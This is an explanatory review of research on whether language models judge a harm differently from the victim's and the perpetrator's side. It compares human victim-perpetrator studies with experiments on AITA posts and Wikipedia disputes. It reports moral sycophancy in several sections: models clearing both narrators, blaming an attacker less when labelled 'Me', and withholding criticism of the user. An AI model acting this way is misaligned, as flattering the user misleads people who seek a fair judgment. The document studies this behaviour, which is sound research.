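# Whether language models judge the same harm differently from the victim's side and the perpetrator's side

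## How victims, perpetrators and onlookers judge the same harm

Victims tend to describe a harm as larger, more deliberate and less excusable than perpetrators do, and the same person will give either kind of account depending on their role. Psychologists call this the victim-perpetrator asymmetry. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing that includes many complaints and excuses, and people now ask them who is right in a quarrel. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models also judge a harm differently when they read about it from the victim's side and from the perpetrator's, using the human studies as the standard of comparison.

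Suppose Daniel borrows a mug from Ruth's desk at work, and it breaks. In Ruth's account, the mug was a present from her late father. Daniel had taken things from her desk before, and she had asked him to stop. He muttered an apology and went back to his screen, and she still doesn't understand why he didn't get a mug from the kitchen. In Daniel's account, the kitchen had no clean mugs left and a client was waiting. The handle came off while he was washing the mug. He apologized, offered to buy a new one, and thought the matter was settled until Ruth stopped speaking to him over a mug.

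Neither account need contain a false sentence. Ruth leaves out the client and the offer, and Daniel leaves out the father and the earlier request. The example is only an illustration, but psychologists do use a scenario in which a colleague breaks a mug, as Peters (2023), in *The Victim & Offender Magnitude Gap*, notes. (The work is a master's thesis that reviews 21 articles, so it is a guide to the studies rather than an authority on them.)

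### The magnitude gap

Most of this research descends from a 1990 study by Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman, *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*. They asked 63 people for two true stories each, one about a time somebody had angered them and one about a time they had angered somebody else. This gave 55 victim stories and 58 perpetrator stories, and two coders marked what each one contained.

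Perpetrators usually gave a reason for the act that a reader could understand without approving of it, while victims tended to present the act as arbitrary or senseless. A victim's story often included earlier offences and continuing anger or loss afterwards, whereas a perpetrator's was more often about a single episode, now over, with an apology or a happy ending. Baumeister and his colleagues thought this difference could start quarrels. The victim puts up with several provocations and finally reacts to all of them together, but the perpetrator notices only the last one and sees the reaction as an unjustified outburst, a pattern that Ruth and Daniel fit.

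The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the differences can't come from victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people. The paper attributes the bias to the role instead. Later researchers used the term "magnitude gap" for one part of the finding, that victims rate a transgression as more severe than perpetrators do.

The two stories in the 1990 design concern different events, and people may pick a worse event when asked for a time they were wronged than when asked for a time they wronged somebody. Later work partly answers this objection. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and colleagues (2005) collected one story of each kind from 112 children, from preschool to tenth grade. The victim and perpetrator stories were equally long and described similar kinds of harm, yet the children still told them differently. In three studies of couples and friends, summarised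 by Peters, Mikula and colleagues asked both partners about the same incidents. The partner on the receiving end found the incident more unjust and saw more intent behind it, though less so where the relationship was good.

Stillwell and Baumeister removed the objection by writing the event themselves. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (1997), participants read the same story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. A control group read and retold it without taking a side. The researchers could check each retelling against the original story, which isn't possible with memories of a real quarrel.

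Participants in both roles distorted the story to about the same extent, and significantly more than the controls did. Mostly they left out facts that did not suit them. Perpetrators omitted details that showed how serious the offence was or how responsible they were, and embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind actions. Victims dwelt on the severity and played down whatever the perpetrator had done right. In a second study, participants retold the story again three to five days after reading it, and the distortion was still there. In a third, some participants were told to be as accurate as possible, and the pattern still held, which counts against the idea that people were merely playing the part they thought the experimenter wanted.

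The control group matters as much as the two roles, because comparing victims with perpetrators does not show which of them has moved away from the facts. Only a neutral retelling can settle that. The same is true when the comparison is made with language models.

### Where the gap is weaker

The 1997 experiments measured what people included in a story and what they left out. They did not settle whether people in the victim and perpetrator roles would rate the harm differently if given the same facts. Evidence for this "magnitude gap" is mixed. In Peters's review, studies that ask people to recall real incidents find the gap consistently, while studies that ask them to imagine themselves in a written scenario find it inconsistently.

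One set of experiments shows both results side by side. McCarthy and colleagues, in *The victim-perpetrator asymmetry is stronger in situations where blame is being assigned* (2021), first gave participants a vignette of an aggressive encounter and told them to take the part of the victim or of the perpetrator. Those on the victim's side saw more intention to harm. On how much harm the act had done, the two sides did not differ. In the second study participants recalled a real incident, and now victims gave higher ratings for both. (The title states the hypothesis. Making participants think about blame had no effect in either study, according to Peters.)

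A language model reading about a quarrel is in much the same position as a participant reading a vignette, because it has a text and an assigned side but no memory of having been hurt. If the vignette result is the right human baseline, people in that position differ over the perpetrator's intentions but may not differ over the size of the harm. A model that gives the same severity ratings from both sides would then be behaving as people do. But other scenario studies in the same review found that victims rated the offence as worse, so the baseline is uncertain. Peters suggests that the particular story may matter, or that imagining somebody else's injury is too weak a stimulus.

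The human evidence is most uniform on intent. Adams and Inesi found that victims saw more intended harm than perpetrators did in recalled incidents, in daily diaries and in an imagined scenario. They found the same in a laboratory study of 32 people, in which one participant could force a tedious survey on another. On consequences, at least one study found the opposite pattern. In Feeney and Hill's study of 107 couples, the partner who had done the harm estimated its effect on the other's well-being as worse than the other reported. Couples may know more about how their behaviour affects each other.

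The cause of the gap is disputed. One explanation is motive, since perpetrators want to think well of themselves and victims want sympathy or compensation. The other is that the two sides have different information. A perpetrator knows about the waiting client, for example, while a victim may never hear of him. Victims may also remember more of the event because it upset them more. The retelling experiments suggest that motive explains at least part of the gap, since all the participants had read the same text.

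### Onlookers

Somebody who was neither victim nor perpetrator might seem the natural judge of which side exaggerates, but the studies that include such people disagree. In another study by McCarthy and colleagues, 408 participants recalled intentional harms that they had done, suffered or witnessed. Witnesses rated severity high, as victims did, and perpetrators rated it lower. On that evidence most of the gap comes from perpetrators making light of what they did. Elshout and colleagues compared people who had taken revenge, people who had been the target of it, and independent raters. Avengers thought the original offence was worse than their revenge and targets thought the reverse, while the raters judged the two acts about equal in severity. Here the outsiders stood between the parties, which is closer to the result of 1997. (Each side's belief that it has suffered the greater wrong is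 also a reason why retaliation can grow.)

The witnesses' ratings deserve some caution because the witnesses, too, chose which events to recall, and a harm that a bystander remembers is likely to have been conspicuous.

*Do You Feel the Same?* reports three vignette experiments in which 950 participants took the role of perpetrator, victim or bystander in a transgression with a more or less severe outcome. Severity affected moral judgment to a similar degree in all three roles. This is compatible with the magnitude gap, since two people can respond equally to a worse outcome and still start from different levels. It suggests that people in different roles differ less in how they weigh consequences than in other things, such as their beliefs about the perpetrator's reasons.

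### The actor-observer asymmetry

An older line of research covers beliefs about reasons. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by the kind of person they are. Daniel would say he broke the mug because the handle was loose, while Ruth would say he broke it because he is careless. Psychologists call the first explanation external and the second internal, and they call the difference between the two viewpoints the actor-observer asymmetry. For decades textbooks presented it as an established fact.

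Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies found almost no effect. Depending on how he computed it, the average difference between groups (*d*) was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of null results to go unpublished, brought the average to zero. A handful of early studies supporting the hypothesis had kept being cited, while a much larger number that found no effect, or the opposite one, never reached the textbooks.

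The average combines two opposite effects that cancel out. For negative events the asymmetry held, and people blamed circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. For positive events it reversed, and people took credit for their own successes. The asymmetry also appeared in studies that asked people to explain hypothetical events. Experiments on language models mostly use failures and disputes that are hypothetical, at least for the model, so they test conditions in which people do show the asymmetry.

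Whether a model's judgments are human-like therefore depends on which events the test includes. A model that showed no asymmetry would match the human average on a mixture of good and bad events, but it would differ from people on failures alone, arguably for the better.

The magnitude gap concerns the size of the harm, such as how much Ruth lost when the mug broke. The actor-observer asymmetry concerns its cause, and so bears on blame, such as whether the mug broke because of Daniel or because of the handle. Ruth and Daniel could agree that the loss was serious but disagree about whose fault it was, or agree that he was clumsy but disagree about whether a mug is worth a week of silence. The two judgments do influence each other, though. People who think an act was deliberate tend to rate it as more severe, and people who think it was justified tend to rate it as less severe. Researchers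 therefore learn little about severity when they ask only who was wrong, as they have in most experiments on models.

### Language models, prompts and AITA

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages, any of which could make its judgments of harm depend on role.

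Developers first train the model on a vast collection of web pages, books and forum posts, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of Ruth's complaint, it will most likely write the second half in her voice. Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Then, in preference training, human raters, or sometimes another model, pick the better of two answers to the same request, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones picked.

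A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to a trained model. A role prompt is an instruction in that text that assigns the model a part, for example "You are Daniel. Explain what happened." The model has not been harmed itself, so any side it takes in a quarrel comes from its training and the wording of the prompt, such as a pronoun, a name label or a role prompt.

Many of the quarrels in these experiments come from r/AmITheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where posters describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with verdicts and vote on one another's replies, and the verdict in the reply with the most votes becomes the official one. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the poster is at fault, NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is, ESH means everybody is, and NAH means nobody is. The forum gives researchers a large collection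 of real disputes, each with a human judgment attached.

However, readers hear from only one party, usually the accused, because people seldom ask whether they were wrong unless somebody has said they were. Daniel is more likely to post than Ruth. He would tell readers about the waiting client and the loose handle, but probably not that Ruth had asked him to leave her things alone.

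## How to measure a role gap in a language model

A forum post describes a quarrel from only one side. To test whether a model would judge the same harm differently from the other side, researchers have to put the model in the other person's position, which they can do in several ways.

### Putting the model on a side

The smallest way to change the user's role in a dispute is to change a label. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote up 60 disputes, for example between roommates who disagree about cleaning. They gave the model both people's accounts in full, one headed "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story". The model had to choose a side, and the researchers then swapped the headings. Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in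 Conflict Evaluation*, took quarrels between Wikipedia editors and replaced one editor's username with "Me". Both experiments keep the account of events the same and change only the user's place in the quarrel.

Retelling changes more, because the researcher rewrites an AITA post as the other person in the story would have told it. The model reads one version at a time. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses 1,591 such pairs, all from posts whose authors the forum had judged not at fault, so the second narrator is the person readers had blamed. A model that answers NTA ("not the asshole") to both versions has told Ruth that Daniel is at fault and told Daniel that Ruth is. Researchers call this moral sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats it as the clearest sign that a model accommodates its user too much, since no consistent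 judgment could favour both sides.

A researcher can also tell the model to be one of the parties. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) asked models to imagine being either the narrator of a moral dilemma or the person opposed to the narrator. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the record of a failed task and a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that made them either the agent that had done the work or an outside auditor. Role prompts are harder to interpret than labels. If a model is told "You are Daniel" and asked how bad it was to break the mug, it may play down the damage only because it is playing Daniel well.

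A model does not have to pretend to be in a role when it takes part in the events itself. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents made joint decisions that could lead to a gain or a loss, and each agent then stated how much of the credit or blame was its own.

Finally, the text can present someone as a victim without changing who tells the story. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) asked models to rate a person's moral character, with and without telling them that the person had suffered a minor harm. Mentioning the harm raised the ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the model. These ratings measure how good the person seems, so they could rise without the model judging the harm to be any greater.

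### Severity, blame, cause and punishment

After assigning the model a side, the researcher has to decide whether to ask it about the severity of the harm, the blame, the cause or the appropriate punishment. The side can change a model's answer to one of these questions without changing its answers to the others, just as it can for Ruth and Daniel.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how induced emotions change models' judgments, the researchers had models rate moral vignettes for condemnation, for harm and for intention as distinct questions. They found that ratings of harm and of condemnation rose together in the model Qwen3, as they do in people. That correlation is a reason to ask about both, because a researcher who measures only condemnation can't tell whether a shift began with the harm or with the fault. (Even in this design, wrongness and punishment share a rating.)

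Most experiments on role ask the model to choose between two people instead of rating severity. Farzi and colleagues asked whose behaviour in a conversation was more problematic, and Christian and Mazor asked whose side the model would take. These choices can't measure severity because they show only which person the model judges to be worse. Suppose a model would rate Daniel's conduct at 3 and Ruth's at 2 after a neutral account, and at 6 and 2 after Ruth's account. It would pick Daniel both times, so its choices wouldn't show that his rating had doubled. Repeating the question doesn't help, because a model could pick Daniel in 95 runs out of 100 even if it judged the harm to be minor.

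Christian and Mazor measured how strongly the model preferred "You" or "Them" as its answer by taking the difference between its logits (internal scores) for the two. This is a finer measure than the choice alone, but a model can strongly prefer one person over the other even when the harm is trivial.

The experiments described so far differ both in how they assign a side and in what they measure:

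| Experiment | How the model gets a side | What it judges | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and Mazor | One account carries the heading "My side" | Whom to side with | Difference in logits |
| Farzi and colleagues | "Me" replaces a username | Whose behaviour was worse | Share of answers naming the attacker |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | The other party retells the dispute | Whether the narrator is at fault | Share of pairs with both narrators cleared |
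| Li and colleagues | The prompt makes it actor or observer | Internal or external cause | Share of cases that flip |
| *Synthetic Socratic Debates* | The prompt makes it narrator or opponent | The morality of an action | Mean score |
| *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* | It is one of two partners | Its own credit and blame | Share of the outcome |
| *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* | The text presents a person as a victim | That person's character | Points out of nine |

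None of the seven measures captures how bad the harm was. There is also no sensible way to average a difference in logits with a share of flipped cases, so a claim that models favour the narrator by a given percentage has to come from a single row.

Results within a row are also hard to pool. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested the same 1,591 retold pairs under system prompts that gave the model different personas. The model judged both sides NTA in 19% of pairs with an objective persona, 25% with the baseline persona and 63% with the most sycophantic one. How people access a model matters too. Most experiments use the API, the direct connection for programmers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares it with the consumer chat window, partly because companies often tune chat products for warmth and rapport.

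### The formula

For severity, the measurement needs three ratings of the same event. Call them S_V for the rating the model gives after the victim's account, S_P after the perpetrator's, and S_N after a neutral account, a third-person description that takes neither side. The role gap is S_V − S_P, and it splits into two parts:

S_V − S_P = (S_V − S_N) + (S_N − S_P)

The first bracket measures how far the victim's account moves the model's rating from the neutral rating, and the second measures the same for the perpetrator's account.

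In an invented example, a model rates many stories like the one about the mug on a 7-point scale. Its average rating is 6.1 after the victim's account, 5.2 after the neutral one and 4.9 after the perpetrator's. The role gap is 6.1 − 4.9 = 1.2. The victim part is 6.1 − 5.2 = 0.9 and the perpetrator part is 5.2 − 4.9 = 0.3, so three quarters of the gap comes from the model raising its ratings in response to complaints. If the neutral rating were 6.0, the gap would still be 1.2, but 1.1 of it would come from the model lowering its ratings in response to excuses. A user deciding how far to trust the model needs to know which effect is larger.

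The neutral rating doesn't have to fall between the other two. If it were 6.4, the victim part would be −0.3 and the perpetrator part 1.5, which would mean that the model judges the harm as smaller when it hears from either party than when it reads a plain description.

The split is accurate only if the neutral account is neutral. Suppose the account calls Ruth "the victim", and the word raises the model's neutral rating from 5.2 to 5.6. The victim part falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the perpetrator part rises from 0.3 to 0.7, while the total stays at 1.2. Any error in the neutral rating raises one part and lowers the other by the same amount, so it can't be detected from the total.

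The same subtraction works for blame. Farzi and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia quarrels, using the share of answers that named the person who had made a personal attack. They measured how far this share shifted from its value on a neutral transcript when the attacker was labelled "Me", and again when another speaker was. The difference between the two shifts is their "perspective range". The non-attackers include bystanders, since a conversation could have as many as nine speakers, so the comparison only loosely matches victim and perpetrator.

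Studies that force a choice between categories often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes with the role. Unlike a gap, it counts changes in both directions. In 100 scenarios where one agent plans and another executes, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its explanation in 33. In 23 of these it blamed circumstances when it was the actor and the agent when it was the observer, which is the human pattern, and in 10 it did the reverse. The flip rate is 33%, but the net asymmetry is 13 percentage points. The flip rate shows how stable the model's answers are across roles, and the net asymmetry shows whether it shares the human bias.

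### Noise, facts, names and answer options

A chatbot usually picks its words with some randomness, so it sometimes changes its verdict even when the prompt is the same. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 AITA posts three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%, which sets a noise floor of about 4% to 13%. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather mentioned in a post, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and rewriting the point of view flipped 24.3%.

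The researchers treat the trivial edits as noise, but the noise floor they use is a little too high. They count a post as unstable if any one of three runs differs, whereas they ran each edited post only once and compared the result with the majority verdict, which gave it fewer chances to differ. The figure for point of view is far above the floor with or without this correction.

The mix of disputes also affects the flip rate. Across all the edits, 54.0% of verdicts that no one was at fault flipped, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault. The same model will therefore appear less stable when tested mostly on ambiguous disputes than when tested mostly on clear ones.

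Differences in the facts are harder to control than noise. If Ruth's version mentions her father and Daniel's doesn't, a model that rates the harm higher after reading hers may only be using the extra information. Christian and Mazor derived both accounts from one set of facts and always showed both, so that any detail missing from one was present in the other. This isolates the effect of telling the model which party is the user. But it also removes the effect of hearing only one side, which matters outside the laboratory. An adviser there usually hears one party, and the retelling experiments of 1997 found that people distort a story largely by leaving things out. Showing one account at a time is more realistic but mixes the model's bias with the storyteller's choice of details. An ideal study would use both designs.

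Length and style need the same care. Language models acting as judges have tended to favor longer texts regardless of quality, according to earlier research cited by Farzi and colleagues. To vary the viewpoint, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite the posts. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 and agreed that every one kept its central conflict, but the rewriting changed more than the viewpoint. Putting the narrator in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Another version kept the narrator as "I" but removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3%. Most of the instability therefore appeared even when the viewpoint stayed the same. Comparing only the original post with the third-person version would have made all of it look like an effect of perspective.

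A test needs to control for names and for the order of the accounts. The two models that Christian and Mazor tested on disputes also changed their yes-or-no decisions about loans and promotions when the text revealed a person's race and gender. In a dispute between Ruth and Daniel over a mug, the names may therefore bias the model's judgment, and the remedy is to run the dispute again with the names swapped. Christian and Mazor avoided names. They ran each of their 60 disputes with each party as the user and with each account first, for 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts. They also added a blinded version that replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side". The blinded version is a baseline for the choice between parties, as the neutral account is for severity.

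The order of the actions in a prompt can matter nearly as much as the role. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, telling Llama 4 Maverick to be the narrator's opponent lowered its mean moral score from 2.71 to 2.28, while reordering the actions raised it from 2.71 to 3.05. Reordering hardly changed GPT-4o's score.

The number of possible answers also matters. In a quarrel between two people, a model that merely avoids blaming the user will blame the other person by elimination, which looks like good judgment when the other person is guilty. Farzi and colleagues checked for this by comparing conversations with different numbers of speakers. Removing the fixed answers has a larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the post, with no instruction to judge, the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many responses offered practical advice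 without a verdict. Someone then has to sort these free-form responses into categories, and two people who did so agreed on 66.1% of them with five categories and 88.7% with two.

Models also use rating scales differently from people. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and a group of human raters scored 1,580 stereotyped associations for harmfulness. The models avoided the top of the scale, and their scores for a single item varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.61 against 1.00 among people. A role gap of half a point would be 0.5 standard deviations for the people and about 0.8 for the models, so researchers should report gaps in both points and standard deviations. The agents in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* chose the midpoint in 74% of trials when they divided up credit and blame. If agents like these showed no role gap, it might be because they choose the midpoint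 so often.

### Borrowing experiments from psychology

Many of these designs come from studies in which people read a vignette and fill in a scale. Whether they are valid for a model depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses the model as a substitute for human participants has to show that it responds as they do. This isn't necessary for studying how the model will treat its users, because a gap in its verdicts affects them whether or not people show the same gap. The researcher still has to make sure that only the role changes between versions, and finding a gap doesn't show that the model is biased for the same reasons people are.

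Statistical methods borrowed from studies of people can also mislead, because two hundred answers from one model are repeated samples from one system, not responses from two hundred separate people. Asking the model again reduces the noise in the estimate of its answer, but finding out whether the result generalises requires more stories and more models.

A model's training data may also include the experiment itself. Well-known vignettes are on the web along with their results, and AITA posts are there with their verdicts, so a model that reproduces the human pattern on a familiar story may be recalling it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the overlap with their models' training data, but models trained later may have been trained on those posts. Writing new stories is safer, though a model that writes them should not also be tested on them. Van Nuenen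 and Sachdeva kept Gemini out of their panel of judges for this reason. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write their ambiguous failures and then included it among the six models they tested. It had the lowest flip rate, which may reflect ability or familiarity with its own writing.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, show how a model can match people's verdicts while attributing different motives. They reused a German study about a physician, Dr Schmitt, who bills an insurer for treatment that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated Bauer's character and motives on six-point scales, with 200 simulated respondents for each ending.

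Most of the models ranked the four endings much as people had, with reporting generally above silence, but all five rated Bauer's motives differently. People rated a Bauer who reported the fraud as no more motivated to help others than one who kept quiet (−0.01 points) and somewhat more hostile towards the colleague (+0.66). The models all rated the Bauer who reported as more motivated to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility changed little or in no consistent direction. In four of the models, hostility was also more weakly connected to the judgment of character than it was in people.

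The same mistake can happen when measuring a role gap. Suppose a model blames Daniel more after reading Ruth's account, as people might. People might do so because they think he meant to upset her, while the model judges that he was careless, and a blame rating would not separate the two. Human victims and perpetrators differ most reliably in perceived intent, so a replication that doesn't measure intent omits the part of the human result most worth testing.

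A high correlation with human averages is also not enough to show that a model reproduces a human role gap, because a difference between two conditions can disappear while the correlation stays high. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of character across the four endings correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, yet it rated Bauer 4.09 for staying silent and 4.08 for going to the newspaper. Wu and Dreher cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models often exaggerated the size of human effects. So if a model shows a larger role gap than people do, part of the excess may come from this general tendency to exaggerate and have little to do with victims and perpetrators.

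The study also compared viewpoints, but it did not assign people to them at random. One sample of 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. Another sample of 742 read that they had heard about it some time afterwards, and rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower. The models' ratings differed by no more than 0.07 points between the two versions. The first group came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website and had an average age of 34, while the second came from an online panel and had an average age of 49. Age or recruitment could explain the 0.34-point difference, so the models' similar ratings for both versions may not depart from human judgment at all. Wu and Dreher make no causal claim from the comparison, and they call for an experiment that recruits everyone in the same way and assigns the viewpoint at random.

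## What happens when one speaker in a quarrel is labelled "Me"

Farzi and colleagues changed only a username in their Wikipedia quarrels, so a change in the verdict can't come from a missing detail or a kinder retelling. The quarrels took place on the talk pages where editors discuss changes to articles. They come from Conversations Gone Awry, a collection in which crowdworkers had marked the comments that contained a personal attack. The researchers kept only conversations with exactly one marked attack, always in the last comment, so each has one known attacker. Most have two or three speakers.

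In one of these conversations, an editor asks why someone has been leaving impolite messages on the editor's talk page. The other person claims to be an impartial observer whose messages were neither polite nor impolite. The editor replies sarcastically, tells the other person to stay away and ends with a vulgar insult, which is the attack.

For each conversation, the researchers wrote a neutral prompt that kept all the usernames, and another for each speaker, with that speaker's username replaced by "Me". They left the text of the comments unchanged, including any "I" or "you".

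### Noticing an attack and blaming the attacker

Each prompt ended by asking whether the conversation ends in a personal attack, who made a personal attack, or whose behaviour was more problematic. The model answered the first question yes or no and the other two by picking from a list of the speakers, including "Me". The corpus doesn't record who behaved worse overall, so for the third question the researchers counted how often the model named the attacker, which random guessing would do 36.1% of the time.

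The model answered every question under two conditions. In the visible condition, it read the whole conversation. In the hidden condition, it read everything except the last comment, so it had only the tone and the earlier provocations to go on. The hidden transcript contains no attack, so "no" is a reasonable answer when the model is asked whether there was one. On the other two questions, the hidden condition mostly measures whether a model can guess who is about to attack.

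Four models took part: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and gpt-4.1-mini. The pooled results were as follows.

| Question | Last comment | Neutral | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? (share answering yes) | Visible | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |
| Who attacked? (share naming the attacker) | Visible | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
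| | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Whose behaviour was worse? (share naming the attacker) | Visible | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |

The label hardly changed how often the models noticed an attack, but it changed whom they blamed. When the attack was fully visible, they blamed the attacker 8.2 points less often if the attacker was "Me" and 3.8 points more often if the attacker was someone else. About two thirds of this 12.0-point gap comes from the cases where the attacker was "Me". The gap grew to 16.5 points when the last comment was missing, so the label had more effect when the models had less evidence.

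Models blamed the attacker less when the attacker was labelled "Me", even if they had recognised the attack. To check whether the drop came only from overlooked attacks, Farzi and colleagues separated the cases in which the model answered "yes" to the question about an attack from those in which it answered "no". Where the model had noticed the attack, the label lowered blame from 67.7% to 57.7%. Where it had missed the attack, blame fell from 55.8% to 42.9%.

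The researchers also report a "corruption rate", the share of verdicts naming the attacker in the neutral version that changed when the attacker became "Me". For blame, it was 26.8% with the attack visible and 40.6% with it hidden. These figures overstate the bias, because models answer with some randomness and some verdicts would change anyway. On whether there was an attack, the average barely moved, yet the corruption rates were 5.4% and 17.1%, respectively. The shifts in the averages better indicate the size of the effect.

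### Differences between the models

The models differ greatly, which the pooled figures don't show. The table gives the blame results with the attack visible. Its last column shows how often a model named "Me" as the worse party when "Me" was not the attacker.

| Model | Neutral | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" | Names "Me" wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 42.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% |
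| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 45.2% | 73.6% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 21.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 77.9% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 13.8% |

Llama and Qwen blamed the attacker 18 to 20 points less often when the attacker was "Me". For gpt-4.1-mini the drop was 2.1 points, and the margins of error overlap. The pooled drop across the four models was 8.2 points, while their plain average was 10.8. Llama was also less accurate on the nearly factual question of who had made the attack. When the text included the attack, Llama named the right person 76.2% of the time in the neutral version and 52.1% when that person was "Me". The figures for gpt-4.1-mini were 86.2% and 87.0%.

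Mistral's answers shifted only a little when the attacker was "Me", but it wrongly blamed "Me" about twice as often as Llama did. It seems to have been more likely than the other models to answer "Me" whichever speaker had that label, so its small shift is not a sign of fairness.

Farzi and colleagues correctly conclude that the label affected every model they tested, though it had little effect on how gpt-4.1-mini assigned blame. To save money, they ran each prompt only once on gpt-4.1-mini, compared with ten times on the other models. They suspect that instruction tuning and preference training teach models to favour the narrator, and they take gpt-4.1-mini's smaller shifts as a sign that different training could reduce the effect.

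### Two speakers and six

Models blame a speaker more when someone else in the quarrel is labelled "Me". This looks like the victim's side of a role gap, with the model siding with the user against the attacker. But a model that merely avoids answering "Me" could show the same increase, because ruling out "Me" leaves more blame for the other speakers.

A model that knows nothing about the quarrel and never answers "Me" shows how large the effect can be. In a neutral transcript with *n* speakers, it guesses and names the attacker with probability 1/*n*. When somebody else is "Me", it guesses among the *n* − 1 people left, so its rate rises by

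1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n* = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

The gain is 50 points with two speakers, about 17 with three and 3 with six. Real models don't guess at random, and they sometimes answer "Me", so their gains should be smaller but still shrink as the number of speakers grows.

That is roughly what happened. With the attack visible, the gain over the neutral version fell from 13.1 points in conversations between two people to −0.7 with six speakers. With the attack hidden, it fell from 16.2 to 1.1. (A caption in the paper ties these gains to the question of who attacked, but the pooled gain on that question was zero with the attack visible, so the numbers fit the blame question better.)

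Avoiding "Me" would also explain why the models blame the attacker less when the attacker is "Me". A model that won't name "Me" must then name someone else, which is wrong however many speakers there are. A single reluctance to blame the user could therefore produce both shifts. The results are clear evidence that these models blame the perpetrator less when the perpetrator is the user, but only weak evidence that they judge the attacker more harshly when the user is on the other side.

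Although the gain shrinks, part of it may still come from the models taking the victim's side. In a conversation with six speakers, five are labelled "Me" in turn, and usually only one or two of them are targets of the attack. If the models took up a target's grievance but not a bystander's, averaging over all five would make the effect look much smaller. A gain of 13.1 points for one target and none for four bystanders would average 2.6. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to label only the person attacked, or ask for a rating of the attacker's conduct instead of a name.

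### What else could explain the result

Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference between the three questions to subjectivity, since blame leaves more room for interpretation than the presence of an attack. But "Me" was also a possible answer to the two questions whose answers changed, and not to the third. Taken literally, a chatbot that answers "Me" is naming itself, and a model that avoided the word for that reason would look as if it were protecting the user. One way to check would be to use random letters, as Christian and Mazor did in their blinded prompts.

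The attacker also isn't necessarily the worse party. In the quarrel about the impolite messages, a reader could reasonably think the supposed observer started it, and a model that said so would be marked wrong. This affects the percentages more than the comparison between versions, because the attacker is the same person in every version and a consistent judge should give the same answer each time, whoever it thinks was worse.

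The results may also not generalise to other conversations or models. The conversations are all written arguments between English Wikipedia editors about articles, and every attack comes at the end. Three of the models are small open models from 2024, and gpt-4.1-mini is from 2025. The model with the highest neutral accuracy had the smallest shift, so the experiment can't show how the stronger models of 2026 would behave.

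Other work suggests that newer models still have this tendency. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' judgments of the same content, including AITA posts, when it came from an unnamed third party and when the user disclosed it in conversation. When answering the user directly, the models left out between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the criticisms they had made of the third party's actions. A model that withholds criticism isn't necessarily blaming the other person, and these models often avoided evaluating the user at all. The experiment also changed the manner of the conversation along with the label, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "Me" as the Wikipedia experiment does.

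A much smaller comparison in *What Did They Mean?* (2026) shows a difference in the same direction. When models interpreted ambiguous social situations, their interpretation matched the narrator's in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person ones. With so few cases, the difference could be chance.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

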